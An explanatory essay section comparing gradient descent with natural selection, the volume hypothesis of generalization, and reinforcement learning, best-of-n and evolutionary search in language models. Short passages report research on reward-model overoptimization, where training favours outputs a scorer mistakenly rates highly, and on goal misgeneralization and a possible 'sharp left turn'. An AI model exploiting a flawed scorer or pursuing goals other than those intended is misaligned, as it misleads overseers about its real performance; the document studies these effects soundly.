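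Arthur counts this process as cumulative selection because the weights vary, a small learning rate provides memory, and good settings last longer. Arthur's reason for the last claim is that the gradient is large far from the best setting and small near it. That holds in the one-weight example but not in general, because a bad setting also lasts a long time where the loss is high but nearly flat. The February 2026 version of Arthur's paper also required the variation to be random, but gradient descent still trains networks when it uses every training example at every step, which removes the randomness of the batches.

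A commenter on *Optimisation* doubted that gradient descent is selective, since it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another replied that it selects among all the possible small steps, and that the slope of the loss determines which one it takes. On this view, gradient descent and natural selection both work locally, with little or no foresight, and differ mainly in how they propose and promote changes.

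The reply describes the result correctly, but gradient descent does not choose each step by comparing candidates. To find the best small step by testing, a program would have to change each weight slightly and measure the loss again, which takes a billion tests for a billion weights. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, calculates all the slopes together with about as much computation as a few tests. In this respect gradient descent resembles the algebraic solver from the previous section, but it uses the formula for the loss only to choose its next small step.

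A third commenter suggested that selection happens inside the network. Random starting weights may already contain useful circuits, which training then strengthens. This would give gradient descent a pool of candidates to select from, but the commenter offered little evidence, and someone else disputed the idea.

### The equation they share

Whatever gradient descent does inside, a population under selection can follow the same path. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, goes through the derivation for one trait. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population, has trait value *zᵢ* and leaves *wᵢ* offspring, which all resemble their parent. If the average number of offspring is *w̄*, the type's share in the next generation is *qᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*. The average trait value therefore changes by

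Δ*z̄* = Σ *qᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *w̄*)*zᵢ* / *w̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. The slope *β* of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait is Cov(*w*, *z*)/Var(*z*), so

Δ*z̄* = *β* × Var(*z*)/*w̄*

For example, suppose that a quarter of a population has 9 mm beaks, half has 10 mm beaks and a quarter has 11 mm beaks, and that their relative fitnesses are 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The slope is 0.1 per millimetre, the variance is 0.5 and the average fitness is 1, so the average beak length should increase by 0.05 mm. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, since the new shares are 22.5, 50 and 27.5 percent, which makes the average length 10.05 mm.

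If mutations are small, the population stays bunched around its average, and *β* is close to the slope of the fitness curve at that point. The average then moves uphill by the slope times the variance. Gradient descent moves a weight by the slope times the learning rate, so the variance corresponds to the learning rate. A program climbing the same fitness curve from 10 mm with a learning rate of 0.5 would also take a step of 0.05.

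With several traits, variance becomes a table of variances and covariances. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, write the movement of the average as

d**μ**/d*t* = **V**∇*F*

where **μ** lists the average traits, **V** is the covariance table and ∇*F* lists the slopes of average fitness. If two uncorrelated traits have equal slopes but one varies a hundred times as much, its average moves a hundred times as fast. A trait that has no effect on fitness also moves if it is correlated with one that does. Ordinary gradient descent applies one learning rate to every weight and ignores such correlations.

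The population follows the *natural gradient*. This is the steepest way up when a step's length is measured by how much the distribution of types changes, rather than by how many millimetres the average moves. For small steps, this length is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to measure information.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to many other methods, with the formula

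Δ**θ** = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**

Here **θ** is the list of weights or average traits, and **f** is the force, usually the slope of performance. The metric **M** scales the force in each direction. The bias **b** covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and **ξ** is noise. In natural selection **M** is the covariance table, and in gradient descent it is just the learning rate. Bayesian updating and Newton's method, which takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly, have the same form.

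Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so a process can fit it without being selection. The derivation starts from the *Price equation*, which splits the change in an average into an effect of changing shares and an effect of changes in the individuals. Selection is the part that works through shares. With only one network, the share is always 100 percent and the variance and covariance are zero. So by strict accounting, gradient descent involves no selection, and all of the change happens within the individual. Frank gets from populations to single networks by shrinking the variance to zero and replacing it with a chosen metric. This step is mathematically valid, but it removes the pool of candidates that the commenter was asking about.

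### Mutation that behaves like gradient descent

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues found a closer link using a process that does reject candidates. They added a small random number to every weight in one network and kept the change only if the loss did not rise.

A network with one weight shows why this imitates gradient descent. Suppose that the loss falls to the right, and that mutations follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Half of the mutations go left, and the program rejects them. The other half go right, and it keeps them. Averaged over all mutations, including the rejected ones, the weight moves right by

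*σ*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ*

per try. With many weights, the average movement is still 0.4*σ*, in the direction of steepest descent, because the sideways parts of the mutations cancel. This is a version of gradient descent in which the step has the same length however steep the slope is. If the program also accepts some harmful mutations, with a probability that falls exponentially as the harm increases, the average becomes ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. (Here *β* sets how strictly the program rejects harmful mutations.)

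Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutation runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent, apart from some differences in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent.

Individual runs wander much more. A mutation of 7,489 numbers has a typical length of about 87*σ*, and on average only 0.4*σ* of it is downhill. The mutations also have to be so small that nearly half of them are improvements. In the weasel program most changes do harm, so its search is far from this limit. Whitelam and colleagues found that with larger mutations a network can still learn but no longer follows gradient descent, and that with very large ones it does not learn in any practical amount of time.

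This result shows that selection by tiny steps approximates gradient descent. It doesn't follow that gradient descent contains hidden selection, since two procedures can take the same path for different reasons. But the explanation of selection's speed also applies to gradient descent, because both procedures keep partial gains and use a score that rewards them.

### Where the equivalence breaks

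The equation for a population assumes an infinitely large one. In a finite population, chance can outweigh the slope. Otwinowski and LaMont note that in a standard model, a new variant with a 1 percent advantage dies out 99 percent of the time. Gradient descent has no comparable way of losing an improvement it has already calculated, although random batches add noise to its steps.

Selection also uses up the variation it needs. Without mutation or recombination, a population can follow the gradient equation exactly and still only filter the variants it started with. Frank adds that variation shrinks fastest in the directions of strongest selection, which slows progress there until mutation restores it. In gradient descent, by contrast, an engineer can keep the learning rate at any value.

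New variants don't automatically vary in useful directions either. If high fitness lies along a narrow ridge, most random mutations fall off it. Recombination does better when genes have separate, additive effects, because the offspring then vary along the ridge as their parents do. If the genes interact, mixing them can break up combinations that worked. Otwinowski and LaMont avoid this problem in their search program by designing a form of recombination that preserves the correlations between traits, which organisms cannot do.

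The equivalence also fails when the score changes in jumps. A network's accuracy is the share of examples it gets right, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. The slope of accuracy is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs a smooth loss as a substitute, while selection can use accuracy directly.

Finally, there may be no fixed fitness function for selection to maximize when fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing, as it does for the side-blotched lizards.

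### Training as a filter on random networks

A different line of research compares trained networks with the output of a one-time filter. It began as an attempt to explain why networks perform well on new examples. A large network has far more weights than training examples, so countless settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and many of them fail on new examples. Gradient descent still tends to find settings that work on new examples.

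One explanation is that gradient descent steers towards good settings of the weights. The *volume hypothesis* is that most of the settings that fit the data are good, so gradient descent doesn't need to steer. In that case you could draw weights at random, keep only the networks that fit, and get about the same performance.

Good settings might take up more room for several reasons. The usual one, described in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), is flatness. If the loss stays low over a wide region of weights, that region has a large volume, and many researchers think such regions also give good predictions. Another is that random weights tend to produce simple functions, which often predict well. An early experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found that two variants of SGD arrived at particular functions about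 as often as random sampling among networks that fit the training data perfectly would.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about 1.85 million adjustable parameters in total, learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. They trained the network a million times from different random starts on the same 10,000 images, stopping each run when the network made no errors on those images. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images.

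There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images as even or odd, and only about one in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer. Yet a few dozen labellings accounted for 90 percent of the trained networks, and the same ones made up most of the estimate for random networks that fit the training data. Trained networks mislabelled 1.88 percent of the new images on average, and random ones an estimated 1.61 percent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main reason networks generalize, though it makes smaller differences.

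The experiments used a Gaussian process instead of drawing random networks until one fit. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. The result is therefore strong evidence that SGD resembles this approximation, but weaker evidence that it resembles random sampling of the actual network.

In 2023, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, sampled real networks with a "guess-and-check" method, which drew every weight at random until a network classified all the training examples correctly. On two-class tasks with very few examples, using versions of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, guess-and-check achieved test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Counting volume and sampling starting weights test nearly the same idea. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network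 at Random* (2025) explains, engineers usually start training from weights drawn from a simple random distribution, so the two approaches give similar predictions.

### Newer tests

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this agreement to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent.

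Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network gets every training image right. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training in effect stops with some images only just on the correct side of the boundary. Guess-and-check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number doesn't change which class the network predicts.

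Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Extra width improved SGD's results but hardly affected random networks, so they credited SGD with the gain. Extra depth made both worse by similar amounts, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, from 2025, studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network. It proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width and that gradient descent beats it, but guess-and-check improves with depth. The two studies disagree about depth, so its effect probably varies with the task or the type of network.

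These experiments used at most 32 training images. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used far more data and estimated the volumes with methods from molecular physics instead of sampling networks. In many of their models, typical networks that fit the data did as well as or better than networks trained by carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

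Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on ten-way classification with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Their program explored the possible settings of the weights by flipping a few at a time. Each time a combination of training and test accuracy came up, the program added a penalty that made it less likely to enter that combination again. (The frequency-based method that solved the trap problem works on a similar principle.) The accumulated penalties eventually showed how many settings produced each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

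The table gives test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The last column divides the error rate of random networks by that of networks trained by gradient descent.

| Training images | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
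| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

In all three architectures that Pakman and colleagues tested, the gap fell from 21–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 with 600. They conclude that gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

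The ratios of error rates make this less clear. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods improve. On clothing the ratio fell too, but on digits it rose for all three architectures. With 600 digit images, random networks made about twice as many errors as trained ones. The networks were also small and had an unusual restriction on their weights. The volume hypothesis remains plausible for large datasets, but this experiment doesn't settle it.

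### Similar endpoints at very different cost

Even if training produces the kind of network a filter would select, no real filter could find one that fits a large training set. If random networks labelled images by coin flips, about one in 65,000 would fit Peleg and Hein's 16 images, which is a manageable number of draws. Each additional image would double the number of draws needed.

Random networks that fit some images do better than coin flips on the next one, but the number of draws a filter needs still grows much too fast with the number of images. The chance that a random network fits all 10,000 of Mingard and colleagues' images is the chance that it gets the first one right, times the chance that a network that got the first right also gets the second right, and so on. They estimate that random networks that fit all 10,000 images get a new one right 98.4 percent of the time, and networks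 that fit fewer should do worse. Even if every factor were 98.4 percent, the product would be less than one in 10⁷⁰, so a filter would need more than 10⁷⁰ draws. SGD with their batch size of 32 goes through all the images in 313 updates and needs only a limited number of such passes.

A process that builds on earlier results can thus produce the same kind of winner as a filter. Multilevel splitting is designed to do this, and if the volume hypothesis is right, gradient descent does something similar without being designed to.

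The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that training is a weak form of optimization. Fitting the 10,000 images takes at least 234 bits of optimization relative to random weights, whatever the training method. The dispute is about which networks training produces among those that fit the images. If the volume hypothesis holds, how a trained network treats new inputs depends mainly on its architecture and training data. If Peleg and Hein's results carry over to large networks, it also depends on the path training took.

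### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the best-known example of what strong selection can produce, and some people expect AI training to follow the same pattern. They argue that evolution, a slow outer process, produced a much faster inner one in the human brain, whose abilities soon went far beyond what evolution had put there directly. Training might likewise produce an inner learner whose abilities suddenly and greatly increase, an event they call a "sharp left turn".

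In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that humanity advanced so quickly for a reason that does not apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies, and only small changes in the genes of the species remain. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

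On this account, the leap came from a huge amount of learning that earlier generations had discarded. AI training has no comparable waste. Evolution changes the genes that build a learning brain, whereas gradient descent changes the weights, which hold what the network has learned, and each update builds on the last. Developers also use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to search over millions of small ones. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune the design of GPT-4, then its leading model, as it did for the final training run.

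The figure of 100,000 is very rough because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, though a large population can gain many bits in a generation by testing many variants at once. Even if each generation were worth a thousand brain updates, culture would still be over a hundred times faster. Pope's argument depends more on whether culture explains the whole leap. If changes in the brain caused part of it, evolution would still be some evidence that a learner's abilities can jump. Pope holds that improvements in the brain were gradual, but offers no test of this.

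Pope also rejects the use of evolution as evidence about aims. People today often behave in ways that do not spread their genes, which looks like a system trained in one environment and failing in another. Pope points out that people today grew up and learned in the modern environment, not the ancestral one, so comparing them with their ancestors means comparing two separate training runs.

This is a good objection to treating modern humans as a trained model in unfamiliar conditions. The more general worry about selection by results remains, because Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors doesn't depend on human evolution. Evolution shows that selecting for one result can produce a system that pursues others, but Pope's argument makes it a poor guide to how often or how suddenly gradient descent will do the same.

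Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast in other ways. AI systems could speed up AI research, and they have done a growing share of it since 2023. They could also gather and refine the data that later systems learn from. This second route would be the closest to human culture, because each system would pass on part of what it had learned. Pope considers it the riskier one, since repeated rounds could gradually move a system's values away from human ones. Pope still expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans, because there is no comparable store of discarded learning to use.

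## Sampling, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search in language models

Several ways of getting better results from language models use a pool of candidates, which gradient descent does not need. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word at random, using probabilities it calculates. The same question can therefore produce many different answers, and engineers can score them and keep the best. The table begins with the method in which one round has no effect on the next.

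| Method | What varies | What gets a score | What remains afterwards | Kind of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Answers to one question | Each answer | The top answer | Filter |
| Fine-tuning once on selected answers | Answers to many questions | Each answer | Changed weights | Filter |
| Repeating that cycle | Answers from the latest model | Each answer | Changed weights after every cycle | Cumulative |
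| Reinforcement learning | Answers from the latest model | Each answer | Many small changes to the weights | Cumulative |
| Evolution strategies | The weights themselves | Each altered copy of the model | An average of the alterations, weighted by score | Cumulative |
| Evolutionary program search | Computer programs | Each program | A collection of good programs, with the model's weights unchanged | Cumulative |

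### Best-of-n and fine-tuning on the winners

In best-of-*n*, the model answers a question *n* times, a scorer rates the answers, and the user sees only the top one. The scorer may be a *verifier*, such as a program that checks a numerical answer or runs tests on code. When no verifier is available, engineers use a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Either way, the language model doesn't change, so if someone asks the same question again, the search starts over.

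Engineers can also collect the best answers to many questions and fine-tune the model to imitate them, so that it produces in one try the kind of answer that used to take *n* tries. Fine-tuning stores the result of the filter in the weights, but there has still been only one round of selection. Selection becomes cumulative when someone draws answers from the new model and selects again.

Suppose, as an idealization, that answers have ranks from 0 to 1, as in the earlier derivation for best-of-n, and that the model imitates its training answers perfectly. The best of ten answers falls below rank *u* with probability *u*¹⁰. Once the model has learned to produce answers of that quality, the best of ten new ones falls below *u* with probability *u*¹⁰⁰, and after a third cycle the probability is *u*¹⁰⁰⁰. Three cycles therefore match best-of-1,000 with only 30 draws per question. As in multilevel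 splitting, repetition reduces the number of draws needed, but a large enough filter on the original model would have found answers just as good.

If answers are simply right or wrong, a perfect imitator gains even less from repetition. All right answers tie, so one cycle is enough for any question that the model solved, and a question with no right answer supplies nothing to imitate. More cycles help only if learning from the solved questions also improves the model on the others. This can work very well in games. AlphaZero's search finds better moves than its network would choose unaided, the network learns from them, and the next search starts from a stronger network. (*Optimisation* lists this as a mixture of selection and prediction.)

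### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning makes the cycle much shorter. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model might write eight answers to a question, and a verifier gives each one a 1 if it is right or a 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. GRPO also rescales these numbers. A gradient step makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the changed model answers the next batch of questions. Training repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

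If all eight answers are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A group of eight includes a correct answer about 8 percent of the time if the model solves the question once in 100 tries, and about 0.08 percent of the time if it solves it once in 10,000. Questions far beyond the model's ability are like the needle problems described earlier, in which only the target earns a score.

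Each round changes what the next round is likely to produce, so this is cumulative selection by Neander's criterion. But in an idealized form it has the same limit as perfect imitation. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by

exp(*β* × reward)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. With rewards of 0 and 1, every right answer to a question gets the same multiplier, so an answer that was a thousand times rarer than another right answer stays a thousand times rarer. Real training departs from this ideal because all questions share the same weights, and a step that helps with one question can help or harm with the rest.

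### Pushing against an imperfect score

When the scorer is a reward model, both best-of-n and reinforcement learning can favor outputs that it mistakenly scores too highly. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. In their experiment, described earlier, a fixed model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" scores, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned to predict them.

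They fitted one curve to the gain in gold score from each method:

- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

In both, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The constant *α* describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* (not the *β* of the previous formula) describes how soon the scorer's mistakes begin to affect it. Each method has its own values of *α* and *β*.

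The first curve is an arch that peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at a divergence of 4 nats, which is about best-of-150, and the gain is gone at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after looking at up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second curve bends more gently, but it can't be right close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

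Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of *n*, while in reinforcement learning each step starts from the last one and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be in directions that don't affect the score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare how much optimization different methods apply. At equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

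*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A set of *M* comparisons mentions at most 2*M* answers, and nobody can knowingly choose anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gain is therefore at most

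*σ*√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*))

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. A limit of *K* nats on the divergence imposes a second ceiling, *σ*√(2*K*), and whichever is lower applies. The first formula is practically the earlier limit for the best of N draws, with comparisons in place of draws, so a reward model can be no better informed than a filter over the answers in its training data.

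The test used gold scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then used to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*. The evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm, since log *M* alone explained 99.0 percent, but the square root fitted better for the larger reward models.

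Aouad and colleagues also tested what they call an idealized form of reinforcement learning and found that the same law held. But this procedure only reweights the same 8,192 answers by exp(*β* × reward), without training a language model, so the test compares one kind of filter with another. Real reinforcement learning can produce answers outside the original pool, and the test doesn't show whether it follows the same law.

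### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

According to the *filter reading* of reinforcement learning, training only makes the base model's rare answers common. If so, a filter that draws enough answers from the base model and checks them with a verifier would solve the same questions as the trained model.

Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* answers is right. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly is *s*, its expected pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Suppose a base model gets one question right 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these figures to 95 percent and 0.1 percent. With one try per question, the trained model scores 48 percent and the base model 26 percent. With 128 tries, the base model scores 96 percent and the trained model 56 percent, because the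 base model will nearly always have answered the second question correctly at least once.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher with one try, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training questions solved on the first try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

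With so many tries, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school mathematics questions that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. They also found that the base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

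*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised the first-try score of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

If these results hold generally, the trained model has learned to produce the answers that a filter would have selected from the base model's samples. That can still be very useful. A user with no verifier cannot tell which of 128 answers is right, so a model that is right the first time can do things for that user that the base model can't.

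### Longer training

ProRL (2025) argued that the base models had already been trained too much on mathematics, and that longer training on a wider range of tasks does add abilities. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks that included logic puzzles, and regularly reset the reference model that limits how far training can change the model.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 tries per question and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175. Two batches of answers from the same model would also differ on some questions, but the gains and losses should be about equal.

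Even a large improvement can be consistent with the filter reading. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of the puzzles on the first try, compared with 12 percent for its starting model, but with 2,048 tries each, both solved all of them. A filter of 2,048 draws supplies 11 bits, so training permanently achieved roughly what such a filter would have done. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28 percent on the first try, compared with 4 percent for its starting model, but with 1,024 tries ProRL solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

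ProRL kept its lead on three other tasks even at the largest number of tries, which suggests that some of its gains extended what the model could do. Most of the 48 new questions were outside mathematics, as its developers would have expected. But Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they tested, including models with 14 billion parameters.

Some of the loss comes from the training method, not the starting model. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Imitation maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues found a similar difference when a model learned from a stronger model's solutions. In both studies, the solutions used for imitation can include ones the model would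 hardly ever have written itself.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated sampling to find questions at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those questions, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256. The new solutions came from the teacher, much as a bacterium can acquire a gene from another species, so the result is consistent with the view that ordinary reinforcement learning filters solutions the model can already produce.

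### New combinations of old steps

A better argument against the filter reading is that training on easy problems might make hard ones solvable. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a five-step problem. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or 17 percent.

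They treat the first figure as a practical zero, but a filter could still work at that rate. The chance of at least one success is 27 percent with 128 tries and 91 percent with 1,000. Their argument is stronger for longer problems. With 20 steps, the untrained model would need about 29 billion tries on average, and the trained one about 1,250. The filter reading would still be true in principle, since the base model has some chance of writing the solution, but no one could run the filter.

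Reinforcement learning can reward single steps when they appear as short problems of their own. When a longer problem needs all of those steps, the improvements multiply, as they do across stages of selection.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea in four invented algebraic systems, including one based on moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, including some with a single operation.

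Other experiments disagree about how far reinforcement learning generalizes beyond its training problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning improved results on puzzles with more numbers than any in training, and on solutions with a structure not seen before. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well but often failed on problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

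The difference may lie in how much the combination has to be learned. In Wang and colleagues' systems, a long problem is a chain of familiar operations, while *OMEGA*'s problems require the solver to work out how two skills fit together. Practice at combining seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, linked so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69 percent accuracy after this training, compared with 40 percent after training on ordinary problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the averages were 78 and 58 percent. Unlike pass@k figures, these averages don't show whether the original model could have solved the same chains with many more tries.

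*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separated choosing a strategy from getting better at carrying it out. The problems used an arithmetic with only 11 numbers, each given an unfamiliar label. In some problems, the task was to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations, which suits working forwards. In others, the task was to find the starting number from the result, which suits working backwards.

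In one experiment, a model was taught to work only forwards, a second only backwards, and a third to choose between the two at random. All three then scored about 80 percent on problems with two to five steps. During reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the first model levelled off at about 60 percent and the second at about 50 percent, but the third reached at least 95 percent because it learned which strategy to use for each kind of problem.

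Most of the third model's gain therefore came from selecting among strategies it already had. Improvement within a strategy contributed less and required training problems harder than the earlier ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any run. This supports the view that training filters existing kinds of reasoning, but not the view that it filters existing solutions, since a model that has learned when to work backwards can solve many problems it has never seen.

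The filter reading fits most of what researchers have measured for ordinary training on ordinary problems. It fits less well when a model is trained on the parts of a long task and then has to chain them. The experiments also used fairly small models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, and most had far less training than the leading companies now give their systems. The results show how current recipes behave at that scale, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

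### Evolution strategies

Reinforcement learning compares a model's answers and uses gradient descent to change the model, while *evolution strategies* compares slightly different copies of the model. The algorithm makes each copy by adding small random numbers to all the weights, then scores the copies on a set of tasks. It averages the random changes, counting those from higher-scoring copies more heavily, adds this average to the original weights, and repeats the process from there.

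The one-weight network from the previous section shows how this replaces the gradient. At *w* = 1, two copies with weights 1.1 and 0.9 have losses of 14.44 and 17.64. Dividing the difference in loss by the difference in weight gives −16, the same slope that gradient descent calculates. The algorithm needs only the scores, so it also works when the score changes in jumps.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, without first reducing the number of weights to search. The paper describes the method as a real alternative to reinforcement learning. Most researchers had assumed that it couldn't work for large models. A random change to a billion weights is almost at right angles to the best direction, with typically only about one part in 30,000 of its length pointing that way.

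One possible explanation is that many changes to a trained model would improve it on a given task, so random search does not have to find a particular one. This would resemble the weasel program, in which any wrong letter can be the next one corrected. Whether or not this is right, the process is cumulative selection in a stricter sense than gradient descent, because it has a real population whose members differ in score.

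### Program search with a fixed model

A search can also be cumulative even if the language model never changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs that score well on a problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which generates altered versions. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the new programs, and the system adds the good ones to the population.

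AlphaEvolve carries progress from one round to the next as text, by showing the model programs from earlier rounds. These examples change what the model is likely to propose, which is enough to make the selection cumulative. AlphaEvolve also keeps programs of different kinds and lets several populations evolve partly separately, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

According to Google DeepMind's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the system of that name found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous general method needed 49, and nobody had improved on it for 56 years. In total, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in 75 percent of cases and beat it in 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average,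 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, and it made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster.

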